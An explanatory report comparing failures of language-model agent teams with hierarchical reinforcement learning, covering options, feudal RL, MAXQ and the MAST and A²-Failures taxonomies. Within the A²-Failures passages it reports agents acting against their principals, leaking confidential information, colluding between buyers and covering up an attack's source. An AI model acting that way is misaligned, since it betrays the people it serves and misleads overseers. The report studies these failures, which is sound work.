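# How the failures of language-model agent teams compare with those of hierarchical reinforcement learning

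## Managers, workers and teams of language-model agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward over time. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL), a higher-level policy, the manager, chooses subtasks, and lower-level policies, the workers, carry them out. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1990s. Since about 2023, developers have been building similar-looking systems from large language models, in which one model, the orchestrator, splits up a job and hands the pieces to other model instances, the subagents. Some failures of the two kinds of system sound alike when described briefly, but it is harder to tell whether they have the same underlying causes. The answer determines whether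 three decades of work on HRL can help people who build language-model teams.

Suppose a robot stands at the front door of a four-room building, and the caretaker wants it to fetch a parcel from the far room.

An HRL agent starts this job after thousands of practice runs in the same building. Its designer set a reward of 1 for a parcel that reaches the door and 0 for everything else. The manager receives the state, a description of where the robot and the parcel are, and picks a subtask, such as getting to the east doorway. The doorway is the subgoal, the target that a manager sets for a worker. The worker issues movement commands one step at a time until the robot stands in the doorway, and then the manager picks again. The manager sends each subgoal as an entry in a list or a string of numbers rather than in words, and it means whatever the worker has learned to do on receiving it.

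With a language-model team, the caretaker types the request as the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The orchestrator sends a subagent a written instruction to search the north-east room for a parcel with a blue label and report where it is. The subagent steers the robot through tool calls, which are requests to outside software (drive forward, take a picture). After forty tool calls, it reports in one sentence that the parcel is under the table by the window. The orchestrator then assigns a new subagent to carry the parcel to the door. This subagent has no information about the table unless the orchestrator passes it on. Neither the orchestrator nor the subagents have been trained in this building, and they receive no reward at the end. The run leaves only a trace, the full record of messages, tool calls and results.

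### Options and the decisions between them

HRL owes its most widely used vocabulary to Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option, in their definition, is a reusable behaviour with three parts, written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I, the start set: the states in which the option may begin.
- π, the policy: the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition: for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

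Their everyday example is opening a door. The start set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. Their working example is a grid of four rooms in which each move goes in the wrong direction one time in three. Every room has two "hallway options", one for each exit. Such an option may start anywhere in the room or in the other doorway leading into it, follows a shortest path to its own doorway, and ends with probability 1 as soon as the agent is outside the room. A single step north also counts as an option, so a manager can choose between long and short behaviours from the same set.

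Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which each decision takes one time step and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Options break these assumptions because they last for varying numbers of steps, and partway through one, the state alone does not determine what happens next. For example, an agent picking up an object may act differently from one putting it down, even in the same position.

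But if we look only at the moments when one option has ended and the next is about to start, the chances of ending in a given state, after a given time and with a given reward, depend only on the current state and the chosen option. This is because the environment has no memory and the option ignores whatever happened before it began. A decision process with this property, in which actions take varying amounts of time, is called a semi-Markov decision process. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that a Markov decision process plus a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process. The requirement that the set be fixed will matter later.

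The manager can therefore learn from one record per option, (s, o, r, s′): the state where the option started, the option, the discounted reward over its duration, and the state where it ended. If the option lasted k steps, then r = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ, where γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The manager keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of how much reward follows from choosing o in s, and after each option it makes the correction

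Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)],

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′. Say the robot takes five steps to the doorway and earns nothing on the way, the best option from the doorway is worth 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The target is 0.9⁵ × 0.8, or about 0.47. An old estimate of 0.40 moves up to about 0.41 if α is one eighth. The five steps themselves never enter the calculation except through their number and their reward. At this level an option is, as Sutton and colleagues put it, an "indivisible, opaque unit".

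Hallway options make planning faster. Two sweeps of a standard planning calculation with these options gave every cell in the four rooms an accurate value, whereas with single steps most cells were still at their initial value of zero. Sutton and colleagues admit that this case was favourable because the goal lay in a doorway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not complete the plan, so they had to add single steps.

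### Feudal reinforcement learning

The option triple doesn't specify how a manager rewards a worker, or how much each should know about the other's work. Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) had already answered both questions with a deliberately extreme model of control, the feudal fiefdom. They divided a maze of 32 by 32 cells into quarters, the quarters into smaller quarters and so on, and put a manager in charge of each block. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current block, but only the lowest level actually moves through the maze.

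The hierarchy follows two rules, reward hiding and information hiding. Under reward hiding, a manager gives the level below its full reward for carrying out an order, even a bad one, and nothing if it disobeys but happens to reach the overall goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around before the top level has learned where the goal is. Under information hiding, a sub-manager does not see the task its manager was given, and the manager's superior does not see the choices the manager made to carry out that task. Managers need to see only whether the task they set was accomplished and the cost incurred.

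In the maze, the feudal system started more slowly than ordinary learning but then clearly overtook it, though Dayan and Hinton warned that they had made little effort to tune either system. They also acknowledged that sub-managers have to learn to carry out every order they might receive, including pointless ones, and that a manager's coarse view may leave out details that affect what happens next. In that case, decisions at the higher levels are no longer Markovian and the problem can become insoluble.

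Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the scheme with neural networks and tested it on Atari games. Their manager sets a direction in a learned space of states, looking ten steps ahead. The worker acts at every step and earns an internal reward for how closely the state has moved in the directions set. Vezhnevets and colleagues softened reward hiding by having the worker maximise a weighted sum of this internal reward and the reward from the game. The manager learns from the game's reward alone. They also blocked the learning signal from worker to manager, because it would turn the goals into internal variables with no meaning of their own.

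### The anatomy of a language-model team

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the usual arrangement in its developer documentation. A subagent is a separate instance with its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. This window starts with the subagent's standing instructions and tools but none of the conversation between the user and the orchestrator. The orchestrator passes down only a text prompt, which must include any file paths or earlier decisions the subagent needs. The orchestrator receives only the subagent's final message and may shorten it further before the user reads it.

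The documentation lists exceptions. A "fork" copies the whole conversation so far, some subagents can message one another, and a finished subagent can often resume with its history intact. Subagents can also start their own subagents. If a subagent reaches its turn limit, the software marks the output as partial so that the orchestrator can tell the job is unfinished.

A subagent runs a loop inside its context window. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as thought, action and observation. The model reasons about the situation, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it judges the task complete or finds that it cannot proceed. When the record of these steps grows too long, the software may replace it with a summary.

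Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor all support this pattern, according to *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for how well models delegate. One of its tasks is to make a presentation that surveys research papers. The reference plan for this task uses nine subagents in three waves, and the subagents in each wave work at the same time. In the experiments, each agent had at most 100 steps and two hours, and only the main agent could declare the whole task finished.

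A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, usually don't change while a team works, even after a subagent fails at a search. Anything the team learns has to be kept as text in the context window, in files, or in stored instructions.

### Which parts match an option

*LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats specialised language-model agents as options. It defines each agent by four parts: a specification (role, goal, tools, limits), a policy, a termination condition and a verifier. The policy is the model's loop of tool calls. The termination condition is met when the subtask is complete, verified or failed, or when the limit is reached. The policy and termination condition closely match those in the 1999 definition of an option. *LAGO* adds the verifier, which judges whether the result is valid, and omits the start set.

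Other formalisations also make little or no use of the start set. *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a paper on choosing the set-up of an agent system for each query, includes a start set in its formal definition, but once invalid set-ups are excluded, every remaining option may start in every state. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a subagent by its instruction, context, tools and model, without a start set or a termination condition.

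This matters less than it seems to, because HRL researchers often let options start anywhere too. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long overview of the field, points this out. But a hallway option started outside its own room and doorway has no policy to follow, while a language model will respond to any instruction, sensible or not. The closest thing to a start set in Anthropic's system is a sentence or two describing what each subagent is for, which the orchestrator matches against the task.

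Teams of language-model agents can still be compared with hierarchical reinforcement learning when their instructions are in prose. Klissarov and colleagues list natural language as one way to identify an option, alongside index numbers and goal vectors. But Dayan and Hinton's sub-managers learn what an order means from the rewards that follow it, whereas a subagent interprets an order such as "search the room" using its earlier training on other people's text. The orchestrator has no reward it can use to correct that interpretation.

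Information hiding is the closest match between hierarchical reinforcement learning and language-model agent teams. Subagents do not see the principal's conversation, and orchestrators do not see the subagents' individual tool calls. The motives are also similar, since Dayan and Hinton wanted fewer states to search and today's developers want less text in the context window.

Three things have no match in an option.

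- *Reward.* Nothing in a normal run plays the part of r, so reward hiding has nothing to hide.
- *The state at the end.* The record (s, o, r, s′) assumes that the manager observes s′ for itself. In FeUdal Networks the two levels even share the module that processes what is on the screen. An orchestrator gets a report on s′, and the author of the report is the subagent whose work it describes. If the parcel is not under the table after all, the next decision still starts from the sentence that put it there, unless the orchestrator checks.
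- *Simultaneous work.* An option-based agent normally follows one option at a time, whereas a wave of subagents may change the same files at once. The branch of theory for that is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn and each sees part of the situation. HRL is usually one agent with layers.

Wu and colleagues built an agent team around options and compared it with two systems that lacked its library of agents. All three ran the same model on 150 software-repair tasks. The option-based team solved 60.3%, against 57.3% and 49.3% for the others. Wu and colleagues put the uncertainty at about eight points either way, so only the lead over the weaker system means much. On 50 tasks, the team solved six fewer without the library and four fewer without the division into subtasks, but both differences fall within wide margins of error. Options are a workable vocabulary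 for designing a team, but these tests were too small to credit the option structure itself with the gain.

### A test for counterparts

Klissarov and colleagues argue that a system's learning algorithm, rather than the arrangement of its parts, makes it hierarchical in the HRL sense. By that standard, a team with frozen weights is not an HRL agent, even if its structure looks similar. Its failures may still have the same causes as those of HRL agents, but each case needs its own evidence. None of the works cited here provides a test for this, so this report uses its own test of three questions.

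1. Can the failure be stated in terms of the parts of an HRL agent: start set, policy, termination condition, subgoal, reward, the manager's view of the state?
2. Is the cause the same?
3. Does the HRL remedy work on it?

A failure that passes on all three has a *counterpart* in HRL. A failure that can be stated in HRL terms but arises in some other way is classed as the *same outcome from another cause*, and any HRL remedy that works on it works by luck. Some failures make sense only where several agents act with different views of the situation, and these may have a *counterpart only in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The verdict for the rest is *none*.

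The word "cause" is the weak point in this comparison, because almost any two failures match if their causes are described as loosely as "poor communication". A cause here therefore has to be a mechanism that somebody could remove. The question about remedies checks whether both kinds of system share that mechanism, since removing it should then help in both. Often nobody has tried the HRL remedy on a language-model team, so the verdict is provisional and based only on parts and cause.

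Needless delegation has the same outcome in HRL agents and frozen language-model teams, but a different cause. Ding and colleagues judged that the main agent could efficiently do 77 of the 166 tasks in their benchmark alone, yet GPT-5.6 Sol called in subagents on 93.5% of those 77. In HRL terms, the manager picks a long option where single actions would have served better. In an HRL agent, the cause would be a wrong estimate Q(s, o), which experience would correct as long as the manager kept trying the alternatives. More experience can't correct a frozen orchestrator, because its weights stay the same however often it delegates wastefully. For Claude Opus 5, which delegates more readily than earlier models, Anthropic's remedy is a line in the standard system prompt telling the model not to call subagents unless asked. Developers can also add hard caps on the number of subagents and on spending.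 The comparison could change for an orchestrator whose developers train it on the results of its own delegations.

### Failures in training and failures at work

The difference between training-time and run-time failures matters for nearly every comparison in this report. In a training-time failure, the learning process fails because the policies do not improve or settle on useless behavior. A run-time failure happens in a finished system while it is carrying out a task.

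The HRL literature is mostly about training. Klissarov and colleagues list three remaining challenges in discovering options, all of them about learning: non-stationarity, learning about several behaviours at once, and combining rewards. Non-stationarity violates the theorem's condition that the workers be fixed. While the workers are still learning, the same subgoal can lead to different results at different times, so the manager's old records no longer describe how the workers behave. Another standing concern is credit assignment, which means working out which decisions or agents earned a reward.

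By contrast, researchers compile catalogues of language-model failures from traces of finished systems. Human or model annotators assign each trace one or more failure modes, the named kinds of failure in the catalogue. Because a team's weights do not change during the run, a trace shows how the team behaved but cannot show a learning process going wrong.

So a similar outcome in the two systems can be misleading. When a worker in HRL never reaches its subgoal during training, this may be a temporary stage that a better update rule may shorten, whereas in a language-model team with frozen weights the same failure can recur on every run, and there is no update rule to improve. HRL agents also fail at run time. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. Such run-time failures are the natural ones to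 compare with those of language-model teams, but HRL researchers have written less about them.

Some developers do train their orchestrators, which makes their teams more like hierarchical reinforcement learning. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on delegation in research tasks, cites the Kimi Team's Agent Swarm, in which reinforcement learning shapes how the main agent allocates tasks while the subagents' weights stay frozen. Freezing the subagents also removes one source of non-stationarity, since the workers no longer change while the manager learns. Wu and colleagues used a simpler method, fine-tuning a small orchestrator on records of successful task divisions without training the subagents. It went from solving 17 of 50 tasks to solving 20, which is too small a difference to rely on. A team can also change without any training, as their main system does when its library of agents grows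 from task to task.

The most direct proposal to borrow from HRL also depends on training. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from February, calls the feudal approach "a potential template for learning-based delegation" among AI agents. (Osindero also co-wrote the FeUdal Networks paper.) The paper favors this approach because the manager learns which subgoals bring long-term reward without having to master the worker's job, whereas present-day teams rely on hand-written rules. It also notes that HRL has no explicit way of handling a sub-policy that fails, and that delegation between agents involves authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the division of a task. The paper reports no experiment. It observes that language-model agents, as developers now build them, do not readily support continual learning, and a feudal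 manager that cannot learn from the results of its orders lacks the main advantage of the approach.

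## How failures of language-model teams have been catalogued

The best-known catalogue of how language-model teams fail is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. It lists 14 failure modes, and researchers who built later catalogues mostly borrow its labels or explain where theirs differ. One later catalogue, A²-Failures (October 2026), covers agents that work for different principals.

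### Building MAST

Six experts in the MAST group read 150 traces without a preset list of errors. They named each thing that went wrong, compared new names with old ones, and merged or split them until further traces added nothing. Sociologists developed this method in the 1960s and call the naming step open coding. It keeps the categories close to what the systems did, but the number of failure modes depends partly on who reads the traces and how they divide the failures. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had four annotators, who studied five systems and found 18 modes in four categories. The later version covers seven systems but has only 14 modes in three categories.

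To see whether different people would apply the names in the same way, annotators labelled 15 traces independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Two people can agree often by luck, especially about rare events, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of decisions on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure luck gives 0. A kappa of 0.88 is high, but 15 traces are few. Information withholding, which accounts for less than 1% of all labels, would hardly come up in so small a sample, so the figure tells us mainly about the common modes.

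Reading traces takes people a long time, so the group gave the rest of the work to a language model, OpenAI's o1. It matched the experts' labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Together, these figures imply that an annotator who guessed at the right overall rates would match the experts on about 74% of decisions, because most modes are absent from most traces. If the 94% counts every yes-or-no decision about a mode, which seems likely, the model made nearly one wrong decision per trace on average, since 6% of 14 decisions is 0.84.

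The full dataset contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. ChatDev and MetaGPT simulate a software company, HyperAgent repairs code, AppWorld operates simulated phone apps, AG2 solves mathematics problems, and Magentic-One and OpenManus are general assistants. Only some have an orchestrator that assigns work as the task proceeds. Magentic-One does, for instance, while MetaGPT passes documents through a fixed sequence of roles.

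| Mode | What the annotator looks for | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| *System design issues* | | *44.2%* |
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement or limit in the task | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| 1.3 Step repetition | An agent needlessly redoes a finished step | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out and the agent returns to an earlier point | 2.8% |
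| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents do not recognise that the work should stop | 12.4% |
| *Inter-agent misalignment* | | *32.35%* |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from its objective | 7.4% |
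| 2.4 Information withholding | An agent does not share something that others need | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons towards one action and takes another | 13.2% |
| *Task verification* | | *23.5%* |
| 3.1 Premature termination | Work ends before the agents have met its objectives | 6.2% |
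| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or only part of it | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

These percentages are shares of labels, not of runs. A run with four failure modes counts four times, so the 15.7% for step repetition does not mean that 15.7% of runs repeated a step. The percentages also pool seven frameworks doing different jobs, and a different mixture would give different numbers. The category totals have already changed between versions of the MAST paper. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, gives the widely quoted split of about 42%, 37% and 21% for the three categories, which comes from an earlier version.

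### One symptom, several causes

Suppose the robot's subagent drives to the window five times and finds no parcel each time. An annotator labels this "step repetition". It could have at least four causes, which would look much the same to somebody skimming the trace. The software may have dropped the record of earlier visits when it shortened the context, and a log of places searched would fix that. The orchestrator's instruction may not have included a stopping rule, and would need one. The camera may be returning the same old picture each time, and would need replacing. Or the subagent may have a good reason to look again, because someone is due to deliver the parcel this afternoon, and then there is nothing to fix.

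Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) based their own catalogue, in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, on this difference. They collected 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes on GitHub and another 397 from research papers. For each GitHub failure, they recorded whether the agent, its surroundings or the interaction of the two was responsible, as well as the specific type (one of 65), the stage of the work and the ability involved. In their example, an agent's tool calls keep failing. If the agent retries without using the error message, the failure is in self-regulation, and the remedy is a retry limit and better monitoring. If the agent's request is valid but the outside service has changed its interface, the developer has to track versions of that interface instead.

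Li and colleagues then mapped their failure types onto MAST's 14 modes and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart. This figure is rough. When they judged 50 failures individually, 78% fit none of the modes, compared with 66% under the mapping, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. Developers also tend to open a GitHub discussion when software breaks, so broken tools and services are probably over-represented there. Even so, a large share of failures in practice fall outside MAST, which mainly covers what agents do and tell each other.

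The category names can mislead too. MAST classifies reasoning–action mismatch as inter-agent misalignment, but an agent working alone can also plan one thing and do another. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to a single agent that works alone, using tools to diagnose faults in computer systems. When the agent used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 94% of its traces showed reasoning–action mismatch.

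The 14 errors also don't clearly cover a mistake that one agent passes to another. If the first subagent reports the wrong room and the second searches that room flawlessly, the second has not clearly committed any of them. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, adds a category for error propagation and another for weaknesses of a single agent, such as bad arithmetic. Its software assigns failure modes by applying fixed rules to the error code of each failed action. This makes the labelling repeatable, but the software counts any failure downstream of another as propagated, whether or not the earlier failure caused it.

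*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that created MAST, argues that no fixed list of failures can be complete. It describes software that reads one system's traces and writes a catalogue for that system alone. The researchers ran it on six domains and, for each pair of catalogues, divided the number of shared entries by the number of distinct entries across both. The average was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 would give with five entries in common. For example, a general catalogue would not list a programming agent's choice of a greedy strategy for a problem that needs another method.

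Agreement between annotators shows that they apply a catalogue consistently, but they could all be wrong. Cemri and colleagues therefore also compared their software's labels with those of human experts on a separate set of traces. The kappa was 0.68, against 0.52 for the vocabulary that the makers of that set had written by hand. Neither test shows why a failure happened. An expert who reads a transcript can say with some confidence that an agent repeated a step, but finding the cause would require changing one thing, such as the length of the context, and running the team again.

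Symptom labels are still useful, evidently because they help an agent notice problems even when it doesn't know their causes. In another of their experiments, Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent review its own work in progress. The agent solved 60% of a set of software-repair tasks with free-form reflection, 68% with MAST's 14 failure modes as a guide, and 70% with a catalogue made for it.

The limitation is serious for a comparison with HRL, though. A MAST label can show that a failure can be matched to parts of an HRL agent, but not that it has the same cause as the HRL failure. For example, an option whose termination condition never fires and a subagent that has lost its history can both repeat the same steps, but a new termination condition would help only the option.

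### Old models and newer counts

The teams in MAST's dataset ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and older models, which developers have since replaced several times. The same failure modes may well persist in teams that use newer models, but there is no reason to expect them in the proportions shown in the table.

In a newer count, Sebin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MAST, labelled 310 traces from three models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. On average, Gemini identified 75.5% of the real causes of a fault, Kimi 28.6% and GPT-OSS 12.4%. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini, 4.7 with Kimi and 5.3 with GPT-OSS. Loss of conversation history never occurred with Gemini, but it appeared in 7% of Kimi's traces and 24% of GPT-OSS's. Reasoning–action mismatch appeared in 31% of Gemini's traces, a third of the GPT-OSS figure. Because three models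 differed this much on one task, a single set of failure percentages for "language-model agents" can't mean very much.

The same work shows why a symptom such as step repetition need not be a failure. More than 90% of Kimi's successful runs contained it. An engineer who has restarted a server will check the same gauge several times to see whether it has settled, and an agent doing this job properly will too. Gemini's failed runs contained less repetition than its successful ones.

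*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, applied MAST only to failed runs. The two dominant errors were incorrect verification, which fits the older counts reasonably well, and ignoring input from another agent, which made up 1.9% of the labels in the original dataset. Ignored input was especially common on one software-repair benchmark when the agent did not control the consultations, and much less prominent on a customer-service benchmark. The paper warns that several of MAST's modes cannot occur without communication between agents, so any comparison of failure profiles has to account for how much the agents communicate.

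None of these counts updates MAST's shares for teams. Sebin and colleagues studied a single agent and measured how many traces contained each failure mode, while *Ask Your Advisor* examined one special arrangement and left out successful runs. The best available shares for ordinary teams therefore still describe models from 2025 or earlier.

### Are some modes fatal?

Sebin and colleagues also describe some of the MAST modes as fatal, meaning that a system typically cannot recover from them. If they are right, a developer could attend to those modes first. For teams, the relevant evidence is a table in the MAST paper that gives the percentages of successful and failed runs in which each mode occurs, for ChatDev and for MetaGPT.

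The percentages fit 30 runs per system: 10 successes and 20 failures for ChatDev, and 12 successes and 18 failures for MetaGPT. On those counts, about 5% of the failed runs is one run. Information withholding occurs in one run of each system, and unawareness of termination conditions occurs in two. Two-thirds of ChatDev's runs failed, so a mode that occurred once and had no effect on the outcome would have a two-in-three chance of being in a failed run. If it occurred in two runs, the chance that both failed would be 44% (20/30 × 19/29). These counts are therefore too small to show that a mode is fatal.

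In the same table, successes and failures also add up to the same number of runs for ChatDev as for MetaGPT in all 14 failure modes. Two different systems would be unlikely to match 14 times by chance. It looks as though one set of labels was used for both halves of the table, in which case the second system adds no independent evidence.

Sebin and colleagues have data from more runs, all from their single agent, but they don't apply the distinction consistently. They name incorrect verification as the most prominent fatal flaw, having found it 52% more often in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, but later list it among the errors from which a system can recover. They also classify reasoning–action mismatch both ways. Even a reliable difference between failed and successful runs would not show whether a mode caused the failures, because hard tasks lead to longer runs, which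 give every mode more chances to occur.

### Agents with private files and separate principals

In every system that MAST covers, the agents work on one task for one user and share a workspace. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) removed these conditions in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* The group, based mainly at Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios and used them to derive the 20 failure modes of A²-Failures ("agent-to-agent" failures).

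In these runs, each agent has its own sealed container, with its own documents, tools, passwords and a private brief from its principal. The agents share no files. They can list the other agents, send messages and wait for replies, and one of them, the lead agent, can submit the finished work. Like an orchestrator, the lead agent must get contributions from the others, but they may answer to someone else. No single agent has all the information and access that a scenario requires.

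The scenarios fall into eight families. Four are cooperative and account for 374 of the 488 scenarios; one of these families involves preparing a legal document from files that several specialists hold. Two have mixed motives. In one security scenario, an agent has private orders to cover up the source of an attack while another agent holds the only evidence of it. The remaining two, commerce and contract negotiation, set buyers against sellers. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

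Shekkizhar and colleagues scored each run in three layers: the record of what happened in each container, including tool calls and file changes; whether the submitted work was correct; and how each agent behaved in its messages, judged against its own principal's interests. A dispute over service credits shows why they scored the layers separately. Both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks for a perfect outcome score, but the supplier's agent had revealed information that its principal wanted kept confidential.

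To get from traces to modes, the group first had software tag events such as an agent filing its work before a reply arrived. They then did open coding, as the MAST group had, and finally compared the important tags with the container records. The 20 modes fall into four categories:

- *Discovery and delegation* (5 modes): an agent does not find out what another can contribute, or does not pass it the right work.
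- *Grounding and consistency* (5 modes): an agent acts on a false picture of what the other side has, or the two sides' records disagree.
- *Verification* (4 modes): an agent relies on a claim without checking it, or notices a contradiction and does nothing about it.
- *Conduct and fidelity* (6 modes): an agent acts against its own principal's legitimate interests or breaks the rules of the exchange.

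Unlike MAST, A²-Failures does not report the share of failures in each category, and it limits its claims to which failures occur, not how often. This limit is justified. Each model ran in the product that suits it, with all Anthropic models in Claude Code, so the effect of the model can't be fully separated from that of the surrounding software. Nearly half the scenarios concern law. Analysis agents helped tag the failures, people checked as much of the tagging as they could, and the paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators. Comparing MAST's 9.1% for incorrect verification with anything in A²-Failures therefore can't show whether checking has improved or worsened since 2025.

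### What each group could observe

The catalogues differ most in what they count as a failure. When everyone in a team has the same goal, keeping useful information from a teammate is always a mistake, and MAST lists it as one. But a seller's agent is supposed to keep its lowest acceptable price secret, so revealing it would be the failure. Shekkizhar and colleagues mark two of their failure modes as having changed meaning in this way. They judge that five others occur in both settings, six are related to a MAST mode but more acute between agents with separate principals, and seven, including collusion between buyers, have no MAST counterpart.

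Container records also gave them evidence that a conversation can't supply. When an agent told a colleague that a document was unavailable, the records showed who had it and whether anyone had asked for it. Someone reading only the conversation would see a plausible statement. This may partly explain why information withholding has such a small share in MAST, because an annotator can easily spot a repeated step but has to know what information an agent had to spot what it left out.

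Shekkizhar and colleagues hold that three MAST modes (step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset) require a shared process and do not arise when each agent has its own context. This is hard to accept for the first two, because Sebin and colleagues found both in an agent working alone. Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe agents that repeatedly ask another agent the same question after learning that the answer is unavailable, which most annotators would surely call step repetition. More likely, they set out to record failures caused by separating the agents and left aside general weaknesses of the models.

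Some failures are missing from both catalogues. MAST has no mode for the needless delegation that Ding and colleagues measured, and it could not appear in the other catalogue because no agent can finish that catalogue's scenarios alone. MAST has a mode for an agent that ignores another agent, but none for an agent that gives in to another agent that is wrong.

Agents with separate principals may have opposed interests, and failures that depend on such opposition are unlikely to have counterparts in HRL. In Dayan and Hinton's scheme, a worker serves only its manager, and the designer decides what every level is rewarded for. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a better place to look for counterparts to these failures. Most of the cooperative failures in A²-Failures can still be compared with failures in HRL, because the agents involved have the same goal despite differences in knowledge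 and ability.

### The 14 modes by decision

MAST's three categories are awkward for a comparison with HRL because they separate related errors. MAST puts stopping too early under task verification and failing to stop under system design, but in an HRL option both are errors in the termination condition. Sorting the failure modes by which decision went wrong groups such errors together.

| Decision | MAST modes | Share of labels | Nearest part of an HRL agent |
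|---|---|---|---|
| What to do | 1.1, 1.2, 2.2, 2.3, 2.6 | 40.7% | Subgoal and policy |
| When to stop | 1.3, 1.5, 3.1 | 34.3% | Termination condition |
| What to keep, pass on and use | 1.4, 2.1, 2.4, 2.5 | 7.75% | The manager's view of the state |
| Whether to accept a result | 3.2, 3.3 | 17.3% | The end state, which the manager observes for itself |

A few placements are debatable because the labels describe symptoms. Step repetition is under stopping because an agent that redoes finished work has not treated it as finished, but lost history can produce the same behaviour. Reasoning–action mismatch fits least well because the fault often lies in carrying out the subtask rather than in choosing it. In these cases the agent understands the subtask and chooses a sensible next step, but then does something else.

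MAST omits two kinds of failure. Its traces come from teams with frozen weights, so they contain no example of agents that spoil one another's learning. The teams also each have a single principal, so evidence about agents that mislead or work against one another has to come from other studies, such as that of Shekkizhar and colleagues.

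## Subtasks that are badly chosen, impossible or misunderstood

About 40% of MAST's labels concern a wrong decision about what to do. These include three kinds of failure that need different repairs, so calling them all "specification errors" would hide a useful distinction. The first is a badly chosen subtask, as when the orchestrator sends a robot into each of the four rooms although one robot in the hall could have looked through every door. The work is badly divided even if each subagent does its job perfectly. The second is an impossible subtask, as when the orchestrator tells a robot with no arm to pick up the parcel. The plan may be excellent, but this robot can't carry it out. The third is a misunderstood subtask, as when the orchestrator asks for the parcel with the blue label and the robot brings back a blue parcel. The plan was sound and the robot was able to carry it out, but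 it misunderstood the instruction.

### Divisions that do not fit the problem

HRL has exact terms for what a bad division costs. They come up in MAXQ, a method in which a programmer writes down a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each one. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, takes the value of choosing subtask a in state s, while carrying out a larger task i, and splits it into two parts:

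Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the reward the agent can expect while it does the subtask a. C, the completion value, is the reward it can expect from then until the larger task i is finished. If the larger task is to fetch the parcel and the subtask is to leave the room, V covers the trip to a door and C covers everything afterwards.

The worker that learns to leave the room optimizes only its own subtask. Suppose the west door is three steps away, with the parcel twelve steps beyond it, and the east door is six steps away, with the parcel four steps beyond it. The worker learns to use the west door because it is closer, so the whole trip takes 15 steps instead of 10. Every policy in this hierarchy is the best possible given the policies below it. Dietterich calls this recursive optimality. A hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best overall policy the hierarchy allows, would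 use the east door. Even that may be worse than the best policy without a hierarchy, because the programmer's subtasks may have ruled it out.

Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets the agent solve each subtask "without reference to the context in which it is executed". A worker that has learned to leave a room can do so on any errand. Where the context matters, a designer can supply some of it. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which applies MAXQ to a driving-style problem of choosing exits, recommends passing the relevant features of the state to the subtask as parameters. In the parcel example, that means telling the worker where the parcel is, which gives the worker more cases to learn.

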